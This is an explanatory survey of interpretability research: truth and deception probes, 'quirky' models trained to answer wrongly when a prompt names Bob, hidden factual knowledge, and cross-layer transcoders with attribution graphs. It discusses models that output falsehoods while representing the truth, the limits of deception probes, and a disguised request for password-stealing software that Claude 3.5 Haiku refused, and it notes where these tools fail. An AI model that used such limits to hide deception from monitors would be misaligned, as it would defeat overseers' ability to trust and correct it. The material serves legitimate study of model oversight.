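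Burns and colleagues' results suggest that the consistency loss contributes little. They also applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most and ignores consistency, to the differences between the two activations in each pair. PCA was right 70.1 per cent of the time, almost as often as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues later found that the two methods agreed on individual questions more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. Most of CCS's success therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs.

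### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether distractors mislead these methods in practice. Their main experiments used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and positive and negative film reviews. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS, PCA and a clustering method classified the reviews well without these words, but with them accuracy fell to chance, 50 per cent. PCA and clustering now separated "Banana" from "Shed", and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values.

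A more realistic distractor gave the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A smaller model trained to follow instructions was more robust and showed a clear effect only when Alice's opinion was repeated several times.

In a third test, the prompt showed Alice classifying other texts by topic and answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. It did not give her opinion on the text to be classified. Almost half of the CCS probes misclassified texts about companies as Alice would, while doing well on other topics. PCA and clustering usually still gave the correct topic.

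Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes in the second test could have been detecting whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared in both Alice's opinion and the proposed answer, rather than representing her opinion. The third test is harder to explain this way, because Alice had not yet answered.

The results of CCS depend on ordinary choices of wording as well as on added random words, which a user could leave out. On questions designed to invite common misconceptions, Chinchilla's activations gave more accurate results when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. Without labels, a user has no principled way to know which prompt is best.

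Burns has suggested that a model may contain only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Adding more logical requirements to the loss may not help, because a coherent person's beliefs also satisfy them.

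### What a probe learns by itself

Labels specify which property a probe should look for, but the probe may learn to solve the task itself instead of reading the solution from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk in part-of-speech tagging. They trained probes on representations from ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun".

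The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same every time the word occurs. For example, "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. ELMo cannot have learned these invented tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
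| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is slightly more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it can also memorise most of an arbitrary list, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was 0.6 percentage points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps the probe memorise.

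*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too unlike real language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which made it look unselective although other tests indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on a control task is entirely due to the probe. A representation that clearly identifies each word makes the random tags easier to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels using the representation, which takes the probe's complexity into account.

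A control is only useful if it can use the same shortcut that the probe might take. For example, the probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will recover the correct answer when researchers insert it elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

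A truth probe needs similar controls. If most of the true statements in a dataset are about famous cities and most of the false ones are about obscure villages, a probe can succeed by detecting fame. Training a control probe on labels shuffled separately among cities and among villages would reveal this, because the control probe could still use fame but not truth.

### Information that the model does not use

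Control tasks do not show whether the model uses the information that a probe reads. A successful edit can also be misleading, as in the counterexample from Makelov and colleagues. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that the edited direction combined one component that tracked the concept without affecting the output and another that affected the output but was normally inactive.

For example, suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but has no effect on later layers. The second number is always 0 on ordinary text, but the model would answer "true" if it rose to 1. A probe on the first number is then perfectly accurate, even though the model never uses that number.

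A researcher now tests the direction (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. The true statement (1, 0) has a value of 0.71 along it, and the false statement (−1, 0) has a value of −0.71. Giving the false statement the true one's value means adding 1.41 times the direction, or (1, 1):

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the model answers "true". The edit changed the answer through a component that does not affect the model's normal answers. Editing the two numbers separately would reveal this, because changing the first has no effect and the second never varies on ordinary text.

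### Predicting a wrong answer without being able to correct it

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between prediction and influence in two small models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B. The study used multiple-choice questions from eight datasets and varied the prompt wording and the order of the options. Classifiers using SAE latents at the end of the prompt predicted whether the model would choose a wrong answer with an average AUROC of 0.715.

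A latent can predict errors for uninteresting reasons, such as responding to a difficult subject or to one of the option letters. The researchers therefore measured how strongly each latent depended on the letter of the correct answer, the prompt's wording, the order of the options, and the topic and length of the text. Only 2,205 of 81,304 candidates passed this screening and further checks on how often and how consistently they were predictive. The researchers chose 55 of these for editing, partly because their directions pointed towards or away from particular answers.

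They edited one latent at a time by setting it to zero, setting it to its average or increasing it, while keeping the reconstruction error. They measured the change in the margin, which is the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong one. Editing the chosen latents in the text of the question or options moved the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for randomly chosen active latents. It also corrected a larger share of wrong answers, but still only about 1 in 530, compared with 1 in 1,700 for the random latents. In total, these edits corrected 35 wrong answers and made 36 right answers wrong.

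Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an existing method that selects latents to detect false outputs. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.775, but sets of 100 random active latents reached 0.761. Information about likely errors is apparently spread so widely that almost any large set of latents contains some of it. Editing HalluSAE's latents moved the margin by 1.76 on average, about 11 times as much as editing the chosen latents at the same position, but it did not correct significantly more answers.

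These edits changed single latents, so many latents acting together could still cause the errors. But the result suggests that the classifiers mostly detect uncertainty, which a model can represent without representing the right answer. How evenly the model spread its probability over the options was easier to predict than the margin in favour of the correct one.

### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

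Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, provide better evidence that a model can represent the right answer while it gives a wrong one. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob's answers treat a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high, so 22 + 59 = 91 counts as true. They trained eight models on each of 12 datasets, for a total of 96 "quirky" models.

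They then trained probes only on prompts with "Alice". On those prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are nearly always the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. Prompts with "Bob" separate the two. The researchers scored each probe by how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance it recovered:

recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75 per cent, which is an AUROC of about 0.79 given an average floor of 0.53 and ceiling of 0.87. The probes transferred best from the middle layers and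 behaved less predictably in later ones.

The experiment also tested CCS, which recovered 54 per cent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. But CCS is meant to learn from unlabelled examples of every kind, including those where the output is wrong. Trained that way, it recovered only 15 per cent, for an AUROC of about 0.58, even though the researchers used correct labels to decide which end of its direction meant "true". This fits Farquhar and colleagues' finding that CCS picks up whatever feature is prominent, since Bob's answers also reverse under negation.

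This is strong evidence that some models represent correct answers independently of what they output. But the setting was favourable to probing. The models were trained to give correct answers for Alice on the same kinds of questions, and their training adjusted them only lightly, so the correct answers probably remained easy for a probe to read. The training also gave the models no incentive to hide the truth from a probe, whereas other researchers have trained models to conceal a particular fact.

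### Answers a model ranks first but never writes

The quirky models had learned to answer wrongly on purpose. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether ordinary models also hold more factual knowledge than they express. They define knowledge of a fact by how well a score separates correct answers from plausible wrong ones:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

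A model has full knowledge of a fact under a given score if K equals 1. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a significantly higher average K than any external score.

The researchers argue that ranking the right answer to a question above every alternative is better evidence of knowledge than classifying separate statements as true or false. A model could recognise that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one, but it would be harder for it to rank the right one first.

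The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected the model's most likely answer and 1,000 randomly sampled answers, and added the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model judged which candidates were correct. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

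One question was which company produced the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The table shows three of the scores for Gemma.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
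| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four wrong answers give eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in three pairs when answers are scored by the model's probability of writing them, in five when the model is asked to check each answer, and in all eight when the probe scores them. By this definition, Gemma fully knows the manufacturer, although it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

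The internal score was higher than every external one for all three models and all four kinds of fact. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, so if the best external score gave a K of 0.5, the probe would give 0.7. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and only 14 per cent for Llama. Asking the model to check an answer was always the best external method, and it did particularly well for Llama. Some knowledge missing from a model's answers therefore shows up when someone proposes the right answer and asks the model to check it.

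In 56 per cent of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. In 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it. The probe's practical use is limited because it can't select a correct answer that the model hasn't sampled. Using it to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. When the correct answer was always included among the candidates, accuracy rose to 32.0 per cent.

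The size of the gap depends on the comparison. The definition covers every possible external score, but Gekhman and colleagues could test only a few, and a better prompt might bring out more knowledge. Their probe was also trained on labelled examples while the external scores were not, so a fairer comparison would use a classifier trained on the output probabilities with the same labels.

The probe could also have used a shortcut. In its training data, the correct answers were the model's most likely outputs, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which produces more unusual text. So the probe might have learned partly to recognise ordinary, well-formed names, and the correct answers added from the dataset would also be names of this kind. Pairing each question with the correct answer to a different question of the same kind would test this.

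K also measures only ranking. In the Volvo example, the probe gives both correct answers a probability below 0.5, so if a user checked each answer separately, it would classify all six as wrong. It gives "Volvo" a probability of 0.080, barely above the 0.065 for "BMW Group". The activations seem to contain information that ranks the right answer higher, which is weaker than what people usually mean by knowing it.

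### From false answers to deception

Deception probes need examples labelled by whether the model is deceiving, not by whether its statements are true. A model that repeats a popular misconception may have no representation of the correct answer, so its false statement is not necessarily a lie. A model can also mislead someone by stating only convenient truths. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on lying because they knew of no suitable test at the time.

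Since then, linear probes have done well at detecting deception, and Kumar's probes transferred to new styles of text. But a new style is a smaller change than a new kind of lie. If every training example comes from a model instructed to lie, a probe may detect the instruction and miss a model that deceives for another reason. A better test is to leave one kind of lie out of the training data and check whether the probe detects it.

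Even an accurate probe may raise many false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose 1 reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive replies but also flags 1 per cent of honest ones. In a million replies, it would flag 95 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged replies would be deceptive.

Mallen and colleagues tried a method that needs no examples of untruthful behaviour. They recorded how the outputs of probes at every layer vary together on Alice's easy questions, then scored each new prompt by how far it departed from this pattern. The score distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. Since both sets were hard, the method was not just detecting difficulty. However, all of Bob's prompts contained his name, so the method might respond to an unfamiliar name as well as to untruthfulness.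 Testing a third character who answers correctly would help separate these explanations.

### Questions nobody can label

Every successful truth probe in these experiments learned from questions whose answers people already knew. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this is a conceptual problem as well as a practical one. Labels record what people believe to be true, and there is no established procedure for labelling what a model knows. If the labels contain a common misconception, a probe may learn to predict what people believe. And if a model surpassed human experts, nobody could label the questions on which it knew more than they did.

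One approach is to train a probe on easy questions and hope that it transfers to hard ones. Mallen and colleagues found that it often did, but they could check this only because they had the answers to the hard questions. On a question no expert can answer, researchers could not tell a probe's error from a discovery.

A probe can still be useful without being more accurate than people if it makes different mistakes. Suppose an expert answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and a probe answers 70 per cent correctly, with independent errors. They are both right on 56 per cent of the questions and both wrong on 6 per cent, so when they agree, they are right about 90 per cent of the time. If the probe had learned to reproduce the expert's mistakes, their agreement would be much less informative.

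A probe like the one in "Inside-Out" can also rank only the answers that a person or a model has already proposed. If "Volvo Buses" is not on the list, the probe cannot reveal that it is the answer.

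## Transcoders as a replacement for parts of a model

Even when a truth probe ranks the right answer first, it doesn't show how the model reached that answer. Transcoders can help show this because they imitate steps of the model's computation. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes a way to replace many of these steps at once and trace how a model arrives at a particular word. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

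### Latents that write to many layers

Models often strengthen the same information over several layers, so a set of ordinary, per-layer transcoders can represent it many times. A cross-layer transcoder avoids much of this repetition. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The latents that read at layer ℓ have the strengths

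a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

where x(ℓ) is the residual stream and E(ℓ) is the encoder matrix. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is a sum over this layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Each pair of layers has its own decoder matrix D. If y(ℓ) is the real MLP output, training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over latents. The vector dᵢ concatenates all of latent i's decoder directions, and λ and c are constants. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty barely increases when an already strong latent gets stronger.

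Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Haiku. The largest dictionary for the research model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent, with 88 latents active per token. For Haiku, the figures were 21.7 per cent and 235 latents.

The merging can greatly simplify an explanation. When the research model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to latents in the first layer.

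### Replacing every MLP at once

A replacement model is the original model with the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLP outputs. This is a harder test than the one used to measure GPT-4's loss gap, which involved a dictionary at only one layer. Every layer adds an error, so the transcoder soon receives activations unlike those it was trained on. Attention runs as usual, but on these altered activations.

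With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. The prompts were short passages from a public dataset. Ameisen and colleagues kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, to exclude tokens that are too easy to be interesting.

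This filter makes a match harder. If the original model gives its first choice a probability of 0.95 and its second 0.04, the replacement would have to change the ratio between them by a factor of about 24 to reverse their order. If the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.35, a factor of 1.15 is enough. The 50 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate for ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. A match also involves only the first choice, so the other probabilities may still be wrong.

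### A corrected copy for one prompt

A replacement model that gives a different answer from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original's answers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and add these errors back as constants. They also record the attention patterns, which set how much each token takes from earlier ones, and the divisors that rescale the activations, and hold both fixed.

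The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this agreement, so it isn't evidence that the transcoder works the same way as the original model.

The local model is exact on the original prompt but may be wrong once its activations are changed. Suppose an MLP outputs 5 on the prompt and the transcoder predicts 3. The local model adds a fixed correction of 2 to match the MLP. If changing an earlier latent then lowers the real MLP's output to 0 and the transcoder's prediction to 1, the correction stays at 2, so the local model gives 3 instead of 0.

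Fixing attention and the divisors makes the direct effect of one latent on another linear. If latent s has strength a(s), its contribution to a later latent t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The weight w measures how much the directions s writes, after any transport by attention, line up with the direction t reads. The contributions to t sum to its value before the JumpReLU threshold.

### The attribution graph

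An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible output tokens. Error nodes have only outgoing arrows, because nothing in the transcoder explains them.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To find the important ones, the method takes the absolute size of every arrow and divides it by the total entering the same node. It then multiplies these shares along each path to the output and adds up the paths. With the shares in a matrix A, the combined influence is

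B = A + A² + A³ + …

The numbers below are assumed values for a tiny graph in which the model outputs "Austin" after a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

| Arrow | Size | Share of what enters the node |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" → Texas latent | 3 | 0.75 |
| Error → Texas latent | 1 | 0.25 |
| Texas latent → "Austin" | 4 | 0.50 |
| "capital" → "Austin" | 2 | 0.25 |
| "Dallas" → "Austin" | 1 | 0.125 |
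| Error → "Austin" | 1 | 0.125 |

The word "Dallas" has a direct influence of 0.125 and an influence of 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375 through the Texas latent, for a total of 0.5. The word "capital" adds 0.25. The remaining 0.25 comes from errors, half of it through the Texas latent. Ameisen and colleagues call the share of influence that comes from the prompt's words the replacement score, which is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 here.

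Longer paths pass through more error nodes. If each step gets 80 per cent of its input from known sources, 64 per cent remains after two steps and 41 per cent after four. This is probably one reason why cross-layer transcoders, with their shorter paths, have higher replacement scores. On a prompt ending in "Examiner interviews are available via", the cross-layer graph scored 0.61 and the per-layer graph 0.37. Completeness, a more lenient measure, counts each explained step even if the path later ends in an error. The two graphs had nearly equal completeness, at 0.80 and 0.78.

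Pruning keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then removes weak arrows. It typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. In one graph for an invented acronym, switching from light to default pruning reduced the number of nodes from 236 to 55 and completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

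Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes. Researchers label the nodes and group those with similar roles by hand, so the final diagram depends partly on their judgement.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that the state is Texas, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. We can't tell which from the text, because Haiku never writes "Texas".

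In the graph, latents for Dallas contributed to latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas latents also connected directly to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues then edited groups of latents in Haiku itself to check whether the model used the route through Texas.

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress Dallas | Texas latents weaken, and Haiku names other state capitals |
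| Suppress "capital" | Latents that promote naming a capital weaken, while Texas latents hardly change |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Haiku gives a word that is not a capital |
| Replace Texas with California | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

For the last edit, the researchers ran a second prompt about the state containing Oakland and identified the latents that represented California. They then activated those latents in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the ones for Texas. The answer changed to the capital of California, even though the prompt still said "Dallas". This is a clear example of researchers reading implicit knowledge from a model and changing it, with the predicted effect on the model's output.

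Suppressing a group usually required setting its latents to a negative multiple of their original strength, because setting them to zero often changed too little. Some other swaps needed even stronger activation, particularly when the replacement was not a US state. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their groups capture only part of each mechanism, so an edit must be exaggerated to compensate for the missing part.

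Some of the apparent confirmation of the graph is also built into the method. Lindsey and colleagues fix the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer at their edited values to avoid counting a cross-layer latent's effect several times. Within that range, one latent's direct effect on another must agree with the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's output, such as the switch to Sacramento.

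The intermediate step, Texas, was easy to guess, and a probe for US states might have found it too. The result for addition was less obvious. On "36+59=", Haiku's latents formed separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum, which combined to give 95. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 changed the model's answer to 98, which is still about the right size but has a different last digit.

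The work on addition also showed how easily researchers can mislabel a latent. Based on examples in ordinary text, the researchers thought one latent meant that a sum ends in 5. When they tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they found that it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could check this label against every case, which isn't possible for most concepts.

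### About a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is a rough judgement by the method's developers, and the published examples come from the successes. Even in those examples, the graphs cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Poetry is an example of partial coverage. When Haiku was asked for a line to rhyme with "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" latent at that point led Haiku to write a line ending in "habit" instead. But latents for planned words were found in only about half the poems examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary may have had no latent for the word it planned.

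Researchers can't use the graph to answer such questions when error nodes dominate it. In one test, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could see latents for refusal but couldn't trace what had activated them. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. People trying to mislead a model often write in unusual ways, so the method may work worst on the prompts that are most important for safety.

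A graph normally includes only active latents, which is a problem when the explanation depends on a latent that stayed inactive. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku invents an answer about a familiar name, one has to know why these latents were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Without such a comparison, one would have to consider tens of millions of inactive latents.

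Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely, as they do in SAEs. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that fired on all of them. Latents also became less general as the transcoder grew. Someone tracking one such latent across prompts would underestimate how often the model uses the same mechanism.

For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues warn against treating a clean graph as evidence that a model is safe. If the method reveals a worrying step on a quarter of the prompts where one exists, for example, finding nothing lowers a prior probability of 20 per cent only to

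0.2 × 0.75 / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 16 per cent

This assumes no false alarms and takes the quarter as a detection rate, which nobody has measured.

### Reading the weights without a prompt

A graph describes one prompt, but researchers can also study the transcoder's weights without running any text, as Dunefsky and colleagues did with the latent for Polish surnames. When two latents are connected directly through the residual stream, the fixed weight V between them is the inner product of the earlier latent's decoder vector and the later latent's encoder vector.

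But overlapping directions interfere, so many large weights connect latents that never fire together. Among the strongest connections of a latent that promotes names of games, many had no evident relation to games. Ameisen and colleagues reduced this interference by multiplying V by a measure of how often the two latents fire together:

V × average(a(s) × a(t)) / average(a(t))

The list then made much more sense, but this correction requires running the model on text again. A connection that matters only for a rare fact can disappear if the sampled text doesn't contain that fact. The formula also misses suppression, because a latent that reliably turns another off will never fire together with it.

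### Why the information moved

Because the local model copies attention patterns from the original, its graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Sometimes this leaves out the whole explanation. In a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by finding what followed "Aunt" earlier. Haiku's graph showed only that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally".

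The omission matters more when a question tests knowledge. Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended and correctly chose "(B) 1945". The graph traces this answer to information at the token after "(B", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In further experiments, the researchers found latents that seemed to mark correct answers and affected the choice, but they had to find them by hand.

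Attention scores can also be broken down into latents, at a price. An attention head compares a vector from the current token, x, with one from an earlier token, y. Apart from a scaling factor, the score is xᵀMy, where M is a learned matrix. If x is the sum of aᵢdᵢ and y is the sum of bⱼdⱼ, then

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢᵀ M dⱼ)

Each term belongs to a pair of latents. In the Sally example, a large term might pair "this word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt". With 100 active latents on each token, one head has 10,000 terms for a single pair of tokens, and errors add more. A mechanism may also be spread over several heads, so examining one head at a time can be misleading.

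Work on this continued after the original papers. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 approach by Kamath and others and plan to adopt a different one from their own earlier research. Their open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, *CLT-Forge*, still holds attention fixed when it computes graphs.

### How a copy can skip a step

A transcoder can reproduce every output of an MLP but compute it differently from the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how well the mechanisms match, as opposed to the outputs. Cross-layer transcoders are especially prone to mismatched mechanisms, because a latent in an early layer can directly write a result that the model computes in a later step.

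A small network makes this visible. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and must decide whether a differs from b *and* c differs from d. Its first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a differs from b, either e or f is 1, and likewise for g and h with the other pair. The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

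The network therefore works in two steps, and i is 1 only if both pairs differ.

Now consider a single latent that reads the inputs directly:

z = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

The sum before subtracting 3 is 4 when the inputs are (1, −1, 1, −1) and at most 2 for any other combination, so z is 1 on that input and 0 on the rest. In a cross-layer transcoder, z can write e = 1 and g = 1 to the first layer's output and i = 1 to the second's. Twelve latents of this kind cover every input on which any neuron fires. They reproduce both layers exactly on all 16 inputs with no latent firing in the second layer, but they replace the two-step calculation with a lookup table.

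The change lowers the sparsity penalty. The table shows the penalty for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) with different dictionaries, when each active latent has strength 1.

| Dictionary | Active latents | Total length of their directions |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for each neuron | 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| One combined latent per layer | 2 | √2 + 1 = 2.41 |
| One latent writing to both layers | 1 | √3 = 1.73 |

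Applying tanh to each length doesn't change the order. Per-layer transcoders can merge e and g, but they still need a latent in the second layer to produce i. Only the cross-layer transcoder can drop that step.

The lookup table stops matching the real network when conditions change. If someone erases e, f, g and h between the layers, the network's i falls to 0, but the latent z still writes 1. The two can also differ on new inputs. With a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the network gives e = 2 and i = 1, while the lookup table gives i = 0.

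Researchers built this network, trained transcoders on it, and found that training does arrive at such a solution. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced all the outputs without using any second-layer latents. A per-layer transcoder correctly used the second-layer latents.

The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while comparably trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, whereas in per-layer graphs it grew steadily with depth. Early latents may be replacing later steps of the computation, as in the toy network. But cross-layer transcoders are meant to merge repeated information into early latents,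 so some imbalance is expected even if they are faithful.

The choice of transcoder can change the conclusion about how a model produces an output. Gemma 2 2B continues the text of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". A graph built with per-layer transcoders included general latents for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these latents made the model write "selling" instead, and it had a similar effect on an invented licence. A graph built with cross-layer transcoders had no counterpart to these latents, which suggested that the model had memorised the text. The experiment on the invented licence favours the per-layer account, but the model's true circuit is unknown.

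This bias would tend to make the graph leave out intermediate facts like Texas, not add false ones. It therefore does little to weaken the Dallas result, but when a cross-layer graph lacks an intermediate step, that is weak evidence that the model skipped it.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the local model predicts the effects of edits. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the real model. One layer after an edit, the changes in the local and real models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Larger dictionaries were slightly worse on this test, although they reconstructed activations better. Choosing a transcoder by reconstruction error alone could therefore result in a less faithful one.

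### The cost of training

A cross-layer transcoder reads from each layer and writes to that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder for each pair. A model with 16 layers therefore needs 136 decoders, compared with 16 for per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI processor, and that training one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours. They find that cross-layer transcoders perform at least as well as per-layer ones for the same training compute, since they need fewer latents.

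Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. It has 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers. Each activation has 2,048 numbers, which brings the decoders to about 18 billion weights, many times more than the one-billion-parameter model itself. The training activations took up about 20 terabytes before compression. Academic groups can now train these transcoders for small models, but the computing and storage required are a serious obstacle for large ones.

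### A match of 98.7 per cent

Per-layer transcoders need less storage and have achieved much higher fidelity in one study. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used per-layer transcoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 models to study software that lets a chatbot save facts from one conversation and use them in another. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the replacement model's top token matched the original's on 98.7 per cent of prompts.

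These results are not evidence that these transcoders are about twice as faithful as Anthropic's, because the two tests used different prompts, models and kinds of transcoder. The 98.7 per cent is about 148 of 150 prompts, with 50 from each of three narrow tasks. Every prompt ended where a fixed answer format called for a particular kind of word. In one task, the model had to choose between adding, updating, deleting and doing nothing. Anthropic used varied text and removed the tokens its model was most confident about.

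It is also unclear how much of the original computation the Qwen3 test retained. Mao and colleagues fix attention and add the errors back when they trace circuits, but they don't specify whether they did either in the fidelity test. The average KL divergence was only 0.0004, which would be surprisingly small on ordinary text if every MLP were replaced without corrections. Either the prompts left little doubt about the next token or the test kept some of the original model's values.

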